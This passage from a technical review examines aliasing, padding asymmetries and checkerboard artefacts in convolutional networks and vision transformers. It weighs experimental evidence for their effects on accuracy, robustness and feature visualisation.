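The revision changed the first layer's filter size and stride and the second layer's stride all at once. Both networks also pool with a stride of two after the first layer, so each has subsampled by a factor of eight in each direction by the end of the second convolution. The revision therefore only postponed some of the subsampling. Its first layer also computes responses at about four times as many positions, and the extra detail could improve accuracy even if aliasing did no harm.

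Two further changes complicate the comparison. The revised network has full connections in layers three to five, where AlexNet split them between two processors. Zeiler and Fergus also capped the size of each filter during training, because a few first-layer filters were dominating the rest. The cap may account for some of the fall in dead filters.

The projection used to make the pictures can also explain why they are cleaner in the revised network. In the original network, it adds copies of an 11-pixel filter four pixels apart, so three of every four pixels in a row receive three copies and the fourth receives two. In the revised network, it adds copies of a 7-pixel filter two pixels apart, so the pixels alternate between four copies and three. This uneven overlap can add a faint grid to the picture regardless of what the network has computed, and the grid is finer and weaker in the revised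 network.

The projection can also hide aliasing. *Walrus* includes the algebra for a strided convolution followed by its reverse, in which the reverse step repeats the coarse map's frequencies across the finer grid and weights each copy by the filter. At a stride of four, a false wave at 0.05 cycles per pixel comes back as waves at 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45. If the filter passes only frequencies near 0.30, only the 0.30 wave survives. The projection then shows the correct fine stripes even though the feature map contains coarse ones, so a projection without visible aliasing is weak evidence that the map has none.

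A better experiment would train all four combinations of filter size (11 or 7) and first-layer stride (4 or 2), each from several random starts, with everything else fixed. A fifth network would compute AlexNet's first layer at a stride of one, apply a low-pass filter and keep every fourth response, so that the layer had as few outputs as AlexNet's but much less aliasing. Aliasing would be the likelier cause of AlexNet's higher error if this network matched the stride-two network, whereas loss of detail would be likelier if it did no better than AlexNet. One could also avoid the projection by showing each network gratings at 0.05 and 0.30 cycles per pixel and recording whether its second-layer units respond differently to them.

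### Lines in response to a blank picture

In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (2021), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues fed an all-zero picture to DeepLab-V3, a network that assigns a category to every pixel of a street scene. Most maps in one of its late layers were uniform, but several contained lines. The lines cannot represent anything in the picture, which is the same everywhere. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so its output for a uniform picture can vary only where the filter overlaps the padding. The same lines appeared when the network processed real photographs.

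Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Mind the Pad* that the process starts much earlier in the network. They fed zeros to a traffic-light detector and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first layer's average was uniform. The second layer's had a border one position wide, lower than the interior on the left and higher on the other three sides. The border grew thicker and more varied in later layers, and by the eighth layer, lines had begun to spread inwards.

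The first layer produces no false line on a blank picture because the zeros in the padding match the zeros in the picture. In later layers the padding no longer matches the input, because each unit adds a constant, its bias, to its sums. If a first-layer unit has a bias of 5, its map of the blank picture is 5 everywhere, and the second layer surrounds this map with zeros. The edge filter then responds as it did to the padded eight-by-eight picture, with a false line (here of 15s) down most of the left border and, after the ReLU, nothing on the right. Each further three-by-three layer can spread the disturbance one position inwards, and after several strided layers one position corresponds to many pixels.

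A unit that produces such lines may still detect something real in photographs. Training may also have shaped its response to the border, since the network can use the padding to locate where the picture ends. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that between 1 and 3 per cent of a model's complexity goes to this border signal. In those units, the response may be learned even though it doesn't correspond to anything in the scene.

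### When the padding is uneven

Padding can also enter a layer on one side only. Let a map n positions wide have p positions of padding on each side, and let a filter of width k and stride s produce m outputs. *Mind the Pad* derives the condition for the filter to use the padding on both sides equally:

n = s(m − 1) + k − 2p.

For a three-wide filter with a stride of two and one column of padding on each side, this becomes n = 2m − 1, so n must be odd. A map 112 columns wide grows to 114 with padding. The filter starts at columns 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 111, where it covers columns 111 to 113, so it never reaches the padding on the right, in column 114.

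ImageNet images are usually 224 pixels wide. ResNets halve the width of their maps five times, from 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14. These widths are all even, so throughout training the filters cover more padding zeros on the top and left than on the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the three-by-three filters in each layer of three trained ResNets and found marked asymmetries next to the subsampling layers.

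They then retrained the networks on 225-by-225-pixel images, a size that satisfies the condition at every step (225, 113, 57, 29, 15, 8). The extra pixels had a constant value and went on a randomly chosen side, so they added no information about the scene. The asymmetry largely disappeared. Accuracy rose in all five classifiers tested, though only by between 0.30 points (ResNet-101) and 0.61 points (MobileNet, a small network for phones). The paper gives one result per network and doesn't report the variation between training runs.

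Two comparisons support the explanation. VGG-16, a classifier that subsamples without padding, kept mostly symmetric filters even at an image size that did not fit its strides. ResNets trained at 224 pixels learned symmetric filters when the zeros were replaced by circular padding, which fills each border with values from the opposite side of the map. The asymmetry therefore requires uneven padding with zeros. These comparisons are stronger causal evidence than the AlexNet one because each experiment changed little else.

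Padding mattered more for the traffic-light detector. The detector gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7 per cent when the light lay in a band near the top of the picture, but detected the same light when the picture was shifted up or down. Alsallakh and colleagues replaced the zeros with mirror padding, which reflects the values next to the border, and retrained the detector. Its average precision, a summary of missed lights and false alarms, rose from 49.58 to 57 per cent, counting only detections that overlapped the true box by at least half as correct. Classifiers probably gain less because objects in ImageNet photographs usually lie away from the border.

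Strides can also give some pixels more influence than others, even far from any border. With a window three pixels wide and a stride of two, every second pixel in a row falls inside two windows and the others inside one. Alsallakh and colleagues set all weights to 1 and counted the paths from each pixel to the output. The counts formed a checkerboard for ResNets, but not for VGG-19 until they widened its pooling windows from two pixels to three. These counts indicate only possible bias, since trained weights can compensate for it.

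### First layers that cut the picture into tiles

Many current networks begin with windows that do not overlap. *Repeating versus Nonrepeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2025) contrasts the first layer of a ResNet, which has 7 × 7 filters and a stride of two, with that of ConvNeXt, which has 4 × 4 filters that tile the image. Vision transformers, which mostly use attention (a learned exchange of information between positions) instead of convolution, cut the image into tiles of 14 × 14 or 16 × 16 pixels. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) notes that this "patch embedding" is a convolution whose stride equals its filter width.

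If the tiles fit the picture exactly, such a layer needs no padding and uses each pixel equally often. Aliasing still occurs, because at a stride of 16, any stripes less than 32 pixels apart exceed the Nyquist frequency. Michaeli and Soudry argue that a single low-pass filter strong enough to prevent aliasing would remove too much fine detail. As in AlexNet, the units together may still preserve all the information in a tile, since a standard base-size vision transformer has 768 units for the 768 numbers in a 16 × 16 colour tile.

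The clearest recent evidence of harm from the tiling comes from *Walrus*, which simulates fluids and similar systems by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Over long runs, grid-like patterns built up in its predictions. Shifting the input by a random distance before each step, and shifting the prediction back afterwards, reduced the median long-run error by 54 per cent and the number of datasets with very large errors from ten of the 19 to three.

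The grating at 0.30 cycles per pixel shows why shifting helps. At a stride of four, its false stripes move six times as far as the picture, so undoing a one-pixel shift leaves them five pixels out of place, a quarter of their cycle. Averaged over shifts of zero, one, two and three pixels, the false stripes cancel while the true pattern stays in place. *Walrus* uses only one random shift per step, so cancellation happens gradually over a run. Its input passes through two strided layers and its output through their reverse, so the experiment implicates the whole resampling process, not just the first layer.

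Shifting helps less when a network runs only once. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) averaged a transformer's labels for street scenes over four positions of the tile grid, half a tile apart. This raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 52.90 to 53.53 per cent. Averaging over four ordinary shifts raised it to 53.22 per cent, so matching the shifts to the tiles added only 0.31 points. Ercan measured the final labels, not the first layer's maps.

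Experiments that alter the first layer have the same problem as the AlexNet comparison. *E-ConvNeXt* (2025) reports a 0.5-point gain in accuracy from a ResNet-style first stage, but that stage also required 0.5 billion more operations per picture, and the paper reports no measurement of grid patterns. Michaeli and Soudry modified a small transformer so that 99.2 per cent of photographs kept the same predicted label after a random shift, up from 83.7 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. However, that transformer starts with a stack of strided convolutions instead of a single tiling layer, and they also changed its later layers.

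Grid patterns also appear in deeper layers of transformers, but their origin is less clear. *Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (2026) measures them by comparing the energy of horizontal and vertical patterns in feature maps with that of diagonal ones. Across five versions of a network that renders scenes from new viewpoints, those with more grid energy in the final layer tended to produce worse images (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.70). With only five versions, random rankings would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 23 per cent of the time.

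Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) used white noise instead of a blank picture in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. The pixels are independent and the tiles do not overlap, so any smooth or regular pattern across tiles must come from the network. The last layer of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, produced patterns aligned with the tile grid, while its successor DINOv3 produced smooth waves. Enlarging DINOv2's tiles from 14 to 16 pixels only reduced the number of patterned directions in its activity from 62 to 61. This rules out the particular tile size as the cause, but not tiling in general.

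A training experiment by Lin and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two small transformers with the same architecture and data, but only one also had to predict the contents of hidden tiles. The part of the last layer's response that was the same for every noise picture was large in that network and much smaller in the other. Both had the same kind of first layer, so tiling alone cannot explain why the patterns persist. In the released models, the patterns built up over the early blocks and were strong by the middle ones. Another possible cause is positional encoding, the signal that marks each tile's position. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes earlier work that suggested this link after finding that transformer artefacts resembled the network's response to an all-zero input.

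## How much aliasing do trained networks contain, and do they depend on it?

In a standard image classifier processing ordinary photographs, roughly half the frequency components in the subsampled feature maps are aliased, yet the classifier still gets most of the photographs right. To test whether it would do better without the aliasing, researchers have mostly added filters that remove fine patterns before subsampling and then retrained the network.

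### Counting aliased frequencies

Subsampling averages several frequencies of a map into one, so Ribeiro and Schön measured aliasing by checking which of those frequencies were strong enough to matter. They computed each strided layer at every position, compared this full map with the subsampled one, and sorted each frequency of the subsampled map into one of four categories. The examples below use a stride of four, where gratings at 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45 cycles per pixel all end up at 0.05.

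| Category | Strong contributions | Example at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No pass | None | The map contains none of the four gratings |
| Non-aliased | Only the frequency that belongs there | The 0.05 grating alone |
| Aliased | A single higher frequency | The 0.30 grating alone |
| Aliased-tangled | Two or more frequencies | The 0.05 and 0.30 gratings together |

A contribution counts as strong if its entry in the full map's transform is larger than a tenth of the largest entry in the smaller map's transform. As written, this test is lenient. At a stride of two, the averaging divides every entry by four, so a frequency qualifies if it supplies more than 2.5 per cent of the strongest component's size. The count also gives a barely qualifying component the same weight as a dominant one, so half the components may carry much less than half of the signal.

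Ribeiro and Schön applied the test to a ResNet-34 that classified 73.3 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly. They averaged over all units and weighted every subsampling step equally. Most of the aliased half was tangled, which is harder to undo. Aliasing was concentrated in the last layers, while the early layers had more components in the "no pass" category, so the overall average probably overstates the aliasing in the first layer.

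The shares were almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified photographs. This counts against the idea that the network fails on photographs that alias more. Aliasing could still lower accuracy on all photographs alike, since every photograph in the comparison passed through the same aliasing layers.

The wave-classification task described earlier shows that a network can keep the information it needs despite such aliasing. The network scored 99.2 per cent even with random noise added to every pixel, over a range half as wide as that of the waves. But each test pattern had only one frequency in each direction, whereas a photograph has many at once, so aliasing is much more likely to tangle them together.

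### Small shifts of the picture

Aliasing could make a network's output depend on exactly where a picture falls on the pixel grid, because false stripes move at the wrong speed. The best-known evidence comes from Azulay and Weiss (2019), as summarised by Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*. Azulay and Weiss found that altering a picture too slightly for most people to notice could greatly change a classifier's prediction, and pointed out that such networks usually don't follow the sampling theorem. Training on altered copies of the pictures helped, but only for pictures similar to those in the training set.

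In the same year, Richard Zhang proposed blurring each feature map before subsampling it. Leterme and colleagues later trained networks with this blurring and measured their flip rate, which is how often the top prediction changed when a photograph moved by one to eight pixels. With standard AlexNet's flip rate set to 100, blurring lowered the rate to 63.8 in AlexNet and from 78.1 to 61.2 in ResNet-34. Top-1 error also fell by 0.9 points in both networks.

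However, a low flip rate does not prove that a network has little aliasing. Leterme and colleagues describe a method by Chaman and Dokmanić that uses the picture to determine which positions to keep. When the picture moves by a whole number of pixels, the chosen positions move with it and the prediction stays the same. The method does not remove fine patterns, so the maps can be as aliased as before. It also does not protect against shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

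### Adding low-pass filters to a ResNet-50

To find out where aliasing does harm, Vasconcelos and colleagues added fixed low-pass filters to one part of a ResNet-50 at a time and retrained it. Without the filters, the network classified 76.49 per cent of ImageNet validation photographs correctly. They expected the filters to help most in the skip connections, which carry a map past several layers and add it to those layers' output. When those layers subsample, the skip connection must subsample too, and in a ResNet it does so with a 1 × 1 filter at a stride of two. Because a 1 × 1 filter covers a single position, it scales all frequencies equally, so training can't turn it into a low-pass filter.

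The results below are for the smallest filters, three positions wide. Each is an average over three training runs.

| Where the filter was added | Before the layer | After the layer | Both | Larger receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 76.18% | 76.10% | 75.76% | 75.27% |
| Max pooling | 76.00% | 76.56% | 76.03% | 74.88% |
| Strided convolutions in later blocks | 76.87% | 76.88% | 76.87% | 76.64% |
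| Strided skip connections | 77.05% | 77.15% | 77.02% | – |
| All convolutions | 74.20% | 73.91% | 70.92% | 73.06% |

Filtering the skip connections helped most, while filtering the first convolution lowered accuracy. The best combination had filters after every strided layer except the first convolution and reached 77.47 per cent accuracy. Blurring does not help in itself, since filters seven positions wide before and after every convolution cut accuracy to 61.52 per cent.

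The last column is a control for receptive field size. A low-pass filter lets each response draw on a wider area of the picture, which might improve accuracy without any change in aliasing. In the control, the network blurs and subsamples the map before applying the trained filter, so the filter covers a larger area of the picture. Accuracy was lower than with the ordinary placements in every row except the last, so a larger receptive field is not enough to explain the gains. However, the trained filter is no longer applied to the full-resolution map, and the lost detail could hide a benefit from the wider area.

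The control is missing for the skip connections, where the gain was largest. A 1 × 1 filter covers one position however coarse the map, so there was nothing to enlarge. At a stride of two, it uses only one position in four. Adding a three-wide filter brings in the other positions, and this alone might account for some of the improvement. A fixed filter that covers the same nine positions but does not remove high frequencies could test this.

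The benefit of filtering also depends on how the network is trained. In runs twice as long, filtering raised accuracy by only 0.40 points, from 77.36 to 77.76 per cent. With random alterations to the training images, filtering raised it by 1.13 points, from 77.32 to 78.45 per cent. Without filtering, the alterations did not improve accuracy, which supports Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that such training can't replace low-pass filtering.

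### Does the first layer do its own filtering?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that adding a low-pass filter to the first convolution did harm because the layer's 7 × 7 filters are already large enough to learn low-pass filtering, so a further filter only removes useful detail. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the 7 × 7 filters did learn it.

About a third of the first-layer filters in a trained ResNet-34 are Gabor-like, which makes them band-pass. At a stride of two, filters with bands below 0.25 cycles per pixel cause no aliasing at this step, but a filter tuned to 0.30 does. If later layers can identify the resulting false stripes by the unit that produces them, the filter is still useful, and blurring would weaken it.

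A three-wide low-pass filter with the usual weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ passes a share cos²(πf) of a grating at f cycles per pixel. It passes 35 per cent at 0.30, so some aliasing remains, and only 65 per cent at 0.20, even though that frequency is below the limit. Adding the filter would therefore lower accuracy whether the first layer had little aliasing to begin with or made good use of aliased detail.

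A result in an earlier version of the study fits poorly with the argument above that large filters can do their own low-pass filtering. In *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on each of eight datasets, using 84 × 84 pixel images. The first layer had 5 × 5 filters and a stride of two. Adding a low-pass filter before that layer still raised average accuracy from 75.27 to 76.96 per cent, and reducing the stride to one raised it further, to 77.86.

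Most of the improvement from the smaller stride came on datasets whose photographs had been shrunk heavily to fit. Accuracy on pictures of birds, for instance, rose from 70.87 to 75.41 per cent. On handwritten characters, which needed little shrinking, it fell from 97.28 to 97.11 per cent. So whether a first layer needs protection from aliasing seems to depend both on the size of its filters and on how much fine detail the pictures contain per pixel.

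The same experiment also shows how hard it is to attribute a change in accuracy to aliasing. Placing the low-pass filter after the first convolution, but still before the subsampling, lowered accuracy to 74.18 per cent. Two convolutions give the same result in either order, apart from effects at the border, so both versions can compute the same responses with the same aliasing. The 2.8-point difference must come from something else, such as how the filter's position affects training.

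### Keeping the fine detail without the instability

If blurring harms the first layer because it removes detail, a method that stabilises responses without blurring should do better. Leterme and colleagues tested this with the complex modulus described earlier. They used it to replace max pooling for the Gabor-like units in the first layer, which were 32 of the 64 in AlexNet and 24 of the 64 in ResNet-34.

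It is not known before training which units will become Gabor-like, so they gave some units predefined wavelet filters to serve as the Gabor-like ones and let the others train freely. They also trained networks with the same wavelet filters and ordinary max pooling, which separates the effect of the modulus from that of the filters. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Treatment of the first layer | AlexNet top-1 error | AlexNet flip rate | ResNet-34 top-1 error | ResNet-34 flip rate |
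|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.3% | 100.0 | 27.6% | 78.1 |
| Wavelets with max pooling | 44.9% | 101.4 | 27.4% | 77.2 |
| Wavelets with modulus | 44.3% | 88.0 | 27.2% | 73.1 |
| Zhang's blurring | 44.4% | 63.8 | 26.7% | 61.2 |
| Wavelets with blurring | 44.3% | 63.1 | 26.7% | 65.2 |
| Wavelets with modulus, blurring elsewhere | 43.3% | 69.4 | 26.5% | 62.5 |

In the last three rows, the networks also blur in their later layers. The last two rows for AlexNet give the most informative comparison. Replacing the blur with the modulus in the striped units lowered the error by a full point but made the network less stable, raising the flip rate from 63.1 to 69.4. This suggests that the blur had been removing detail that helped classification.

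The evidence from ResNet-34 is weaker. The modulus reduced its error by only 0.2 points in either comparison, about the sampling error of a single error rate measured on 50,000 test photographs. When the networks used the adaptive blurring of Zou and colleagues, the modulus brought no improvement (26.1 per cent error with it, 26.0 without). AlexNet's larger stride leaves more aliasing to correct in the first layer, which may be why the modulus helped it more.

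The AlexNet result is a reason not to treat high frequencies in early features as noise. Fine stripes that a layer samples too coarsely can cause problems but also provide useful information.

### Damaged pictures

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that aliasing does more harm when test images differ from the training images, because a network might learn to rely on false patterns that appear only at a particular resolution or level of compression. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The usual score divides a network's error on each kind of damage by AlexNet's and averages the results, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

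Their filtered ResNet-50 scored 70.0, against 76.7 for the published ResNet-50 and 73.4 for Zhang's version. In the 2020 version of the study, their own unfiltered network scored 71.4, so the filters account for 1.4 points of the 6.7-point improvement over the published ResNet-50. Differences in the training set-up presumably account for the rest.

The pattern across types of damage is also not what one would expect if aliasing were the main problem. The largest improvement by far was on frost, where the score fell from 69 to 62. Scores for noise improved by only one point, even though noise is rich in high frequencies, and scores for motion blur and pixelation became slightly worse. Each score comes from a single trained network, the median of three. The results therefore support a modest gain in robustness, but they are weak evidence that the unfiltered network had learned to rely on aliased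 patterns.

### An aliasing ratio for street scenes

A more recent measurement looks at tasks that require a label for every pixel. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, define the aliasing ratio of a feature map as the share of its spectrum that lies above the Nyquist frequency just before subsampling:

aliasing ratio = Σ |F(k, l)| over the frequencies above the limit / Σ |F(k, l)| over all frequencies,

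where F is the map's Fourier transform. They describe this as a ratio of power, but the formula adds magnitudes, which gives weak components more weight. Suppose a map contains a wave of height 1 below the limit and one of height 0.5 above it. The ratio of magnitudes is 0.33, whereas the ratio of powers, which are squared magnitudes, is 0.20.

On photographs of city streets, average accuracy fell gradually as the aliasing ratio rose. This held for a ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin, a vision transformer, so the relation is unlikely to be specific to one network. But the cause may be the difficulty of the scene rather than aliasing, because a street full of thin poles and distant pedestrians produces more high frequencies and is also harder to label. Separating the two would require changing the amount of aliasing while keeping the picture the same.

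Chen and colleagues tried an intervention that stretches detailed regions of a map before subsampling, which lowers the frequencies there, and reverses the stretching later. It improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by 1.5 points in a Swin-based network on ADE20K, a large collection of labelled scenes. However, the method also gives the network more samples of the most detailed regions, adds trained components and refines the final labels, and any of these may explain the improvement.

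The result seems to conflict with Ribeiro and Schön's finding that correctly and incorrectly classified photographs had nearly the same amount of aliasing. But labelling every pixel depends on the exact position of boundaries, which rarely matters for naming the main object in a photograph. The measures also differ, since the aliasing ratio measures how much of a map is at risk of aliasing, while Ribeiro and Schön counted the frequencies in the smaller map with a strong false contribution.

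### The dispute over adversarial pictures

An adversarial picture is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Aliasing is a plausible cause of these errors because it can turn a barely visible fine pattern into a prominent coarse one inside the network.

Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, reports that networks trained to resist adversarial pictures subsample with less aliasing than standard ones. During one fast form of this training, networks sometimes abruptly lose their general resistance, and Grabinski found that aliasing rose when this happened. She also designed subsampling steps that avoid aliasing, which made networks more resistant even without adversarial training. This redesign is better evidence that aliasing plays a causal role than the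 comparison between existing networks, because training on adversarial pictures may teach a network to ignore fine patterns in general, which would also reduce aliasing.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) make the strongest claim in their title, *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*. They changed the subsampling, pooling and ReLU steps of two kinds of network to reduce aliasing. When they tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against a standard multi-step attack, the changes helped a great deal against weak attacks but very little against strong ones. At the lowest strength, accuracy was 11.73 per cent for the ordinary network and 61.67 per cent for the modified one. At the highest strength, the figures were 0.00 and 5.65 per cent, while a network trained on adversarial pictures still reached 42.08 per cent.

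It also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 93.63 to 87.44 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 66.61 to 48.53 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger pictures and more categories. Part of the resistance may therefore come from a general loss of sensitivity to detail.

A further complication is that, besides blurring, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba changed the ReLU by shifting the values in each map so that at least 60 per cent stayed above zero. In ResNet-50, blurring without this shift gave much less resistance. They justify the shift as a way of limiting aliasing, but it also makes the network discard less information at every layer, whether or not the next step subsamples.

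They also divided each network into five blocks and modified the first one, two, three, four or all five. Modifying the first two or three gave most of the available resistance in all but one case. Blurring only the input picture did far less. On Tiny ImageNet it left the ResNet-50 almost as vulnerable as before, with accuracy rising from 4.04 to 4.19 per cent. The vulnerable steps seem to lie inside the early blocks, where the ReLU creates new high frequencies even after the picture is blurred.

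Ribeiro and Schön were more sceptical. They found that adversarial pictures only slightly increased the number of aliased components in their ResNet-34, and did not think aliasing was the main weakness. But this count is poorly suited to settling the matter. About half the components were already aliased with ordinary photographs, and the count does not change when one of them becomes more strongly aliased. An adversarial picture could therefore exploit existing aliasing without changing the count much.

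The experiments make it likely that aliasing contributes to adversarial vulnerability, at least in networks for small images. They do not support calling it the main cause, because a network with much less aliasing still had almost no robustness to the strongest attacks.

### What the measurements mean for a single early unit

Ribeiro and Schön averaged aliasing over all the units in a layer, and the accuracy results describe whole networks, so none of these figures shows how much aliasing a particular unit has. A layer could reach the same average with moderate aliasing in every unit or with a few striped units whose maps are almost entirely aliased.

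Even measuring aliasing directly would not establish whether a unit's feature is spurious. A first-layer unit tuned to fine stripes can respond reliably to a real texture despite an aliasing ratio close to 1. Spurious features can also come from training residue or image artefacts, without any aliasing.

The experiments with added filters don't show whether existing units depend on aliasing either, because they train a new network each time. If the new network is more accurate, aliasing was a disadvantage during training. But the old network's units may still have used aliased patterns, and the new network's units may be entirely different.

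Vasconcelos and colleagues come closer to testing dependence in an experiment with trained networks. They divided the spectrum of the test photographs into 16 frequency bands and removed one at a time. Every network, including the unfiltered ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from the removal of a low band than a high one. At a stride of two, frequencies above 0.25 cycles per pixel can pass through the first convolution only as aliases, so the unfiltered network did not depend heavily on any single band of these frequencies. It may still rely on several together, because neighbouring bands can compensate when only one is removed.

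A first-layer unit's weights are enough to calculate its risk of aliasing. The Fourier transform of the filter shows which frequencies it passes, and comparing them with the Nyquist frequency shows how many will fold. A second-layer unit requires more work because its input has already been through a ReLU and possibly a pooling step, both of which can change the frequencies it contains.

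## When does the pattern come from the visualisation and not the network?

Beyond the first layer, researchers cannot display a unit's weights directly as a picture, so they usually rely on feature visualisations. These can contain patterns that never appear in photographs, and the software can remove patterns that the unit does detect. Both errors mostly affect fine detail, which many early units respond to.

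### Gradient ascent on pixels

Let a(x) be a unit's response to an image x. Its gradient, ∇a(x), has one number for each pixel and colour, giving the rate at which the response rises as that value rises. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the unit through the layers. Gradient ascent starts from random noise and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇a(xₜ),

where η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

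A visualisation can maximise a unit's response at one position or the sum of its responses over the whole feature map. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses the sum for most of its pictures. In early layers, each response depends on a small patch, so repeating the preferred pattern across the picture increases the sum. The paper's appendix describes the pictures for the fourth layer of InceptionV1 as textures, and explains that each is a tiling of small receptive fields. The repetition therefore comes from the objective. A unit that detects one short curve can produce a picture full of curves and look like a texture unit. Maximising its response at a single position would avoid this.

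Unconstrained gradient ascent produces an image full of noise and fine patterns that excite the unit but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* compares these patterns to adversarial pictures, and notes that some of what the unit genuinely detects also tends to appear if the optimisation runs long enough. The article doesn't fully explain the noise, but suggests that strides and pooling are an important part of the cause.

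### How a stride draws a checkerboard

Take a row of nine pixels and a filter with weights 1, 1, 1. At a stride of two, the outputs are

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, y₂ = x₃ + x₄ + x₅, y₃ = x₅ + x₆ + x₇, y₄ = x₇ + x₈ + x₉.

The gradient of their sum is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Away from the ends, the values alternate between 1 and 2, the same imbalance that Alsallakh and colleagues found in ResNets. If the row starts as an even grey, each step of gradient ascent brightens every second pixel twice as much as its neighbours, producing fine stripes that are not in the filter.

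In two dimensions the counts multiply, so pixels receive one, two or four contributions and the stripes become a checkerboard. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this in networks that generate pictures, which often enlarge a small map by spreading each value over a square in a larger one. Computing the gradient of a strided convolution uses the same operation, so it produces the same uneven overlap.

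With the same total energy, the striped row raises the unit's summed response by only about 5 per cent compared with an even row, and the checkerboard raises it by 11 per cent. A conspicuous pattern in the picture can therefore reflect a very small difference in response. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the uneven counts make little difference there.

For a filter with weights w₁, w₂, w₃, the two alternating gradients are w₁ + w₃ and w₂. They are equal for the low-pass filter ¼, ½, ¼, so blurring before subsampling can remove this checkerboard as well as reduce aliasing. Training could in principle find such weights, but Odena and colleagues observed that it is hard for networks to avoid the patterns completely.

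A grid can also appear when the windows cover every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1, −1 and a stride of two. Each pixel falls in exactly one window, yet one pixel in four has a gradient of −1 and the rest have 1. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that in the strided 1 × 1 skip connections of ResNets, three-quarters of the positions receive no gradient along that path. That paper also reconstructed pictures by gradient descent and used a second network to score their quality. The scores were relatively higher when the second network also subsampled with strided convolutions, so an automatic score may not reflect the grid.

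Max pooling passes the gradient only to the position that held the maximum in each window. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced gradients back from the prediction and found checkerboard-like patterns after pooling steps, though the convolutions in VGG-16 seemed to smooth the gradient again. Increasing the stride from two to four barely changed the amount of fine detail, so a larger stride does not necessarily increase the noise.

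Odena and colleagues also tested whether a first layer can impose its grid on pictures made by another network. They trained an image generator against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generated pictures contained strong patterns that repeated every two pixels when the second network's first layer had a stride of two, but only very mild ones when that layer was an ordinary convolution. This is consistent with the layer imposing its grid, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through it. However, Odena and colleagues judged the patterns by eye.

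*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) argues that checkerboards in the gradient also influence the weights during training. If so, a grid in the visualisation might partly reflect what the network learned, and removing it would hide a real property of the unit.

### What the remedies hide

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or by blurring the image after every step. *Feature Visualization* warns that both methods also discourage legitimate fine features such as edges, and *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) repeats the criticism.

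The bias from blurring the image at each step is easy to calculate for a linear unit, whose gradient never changes. If the blur passes a share b of a wave at each step, the wave's amplitude settles at a value proportional to b/(1 − b). With the filter ¼, ½, ¼, this ratio is 39.9 for a grating at 0.05 cycles per pixel and 0.53 for one at 0.30, so blurring strengthens the coarse grating relative to the fine one by a factor of about 75. Even if the unit responds ten times as strongly to the fine grating, the coarse one will appear about 7.5 times as strong in the picture, and a reader would mistake a detector of fine stripes for a detector of broad ones.

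Random shifts, or jitter, do less harm. The software moves the image by a few pixels before each step, so the checkerboard falls on different pixels and partly cancels. Odena and colleagues found severe artefacts when they ran DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in an image, without jitter, and fewer with it. If the objective is the response of the whole feature map, the response mostly moves with the image, and the visualisation can still show a preference for fine stripes. But if the objective is the response at one position, a shift of 1.7 pixels swaps the bright and dark stripes of the 0.30 grating, and averaging over many random shifts removes the fine stripes from the gradient of a linear unit.

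The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* combines shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5 per cent, rotation by up to 5 degrees and further shifts of up to 8 pixels, over 2,560 steps. Scaling and rotation require interpolation between pixels, which usually blurs the image slightly. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) used similar settings, with shifts of 26 pixels and total variation applied every fourth step. Its pictures stayed broadly stable under different regularisation settings, but they showed output units, which stand for whole categories. An early unit that depends on fine detail could be more sensitive to the settings.

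A Fourier parametrisation changes how fast each frequency develops. The software adjusts the strengths of waves instead of pixels, and multiplies each wave by a scale s(f) that is smaller for high frequencies. In ordinary gradient ascent, this multiplies a wave's growth by s(f)². If s(f) falls as 1/f, roughly as wave strengths do in photographs, the 0.05 grating grows 36 times as fast as the 0.30 grating for the same gradient. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, which evens out the step sizes and would bring the factor closer to six.

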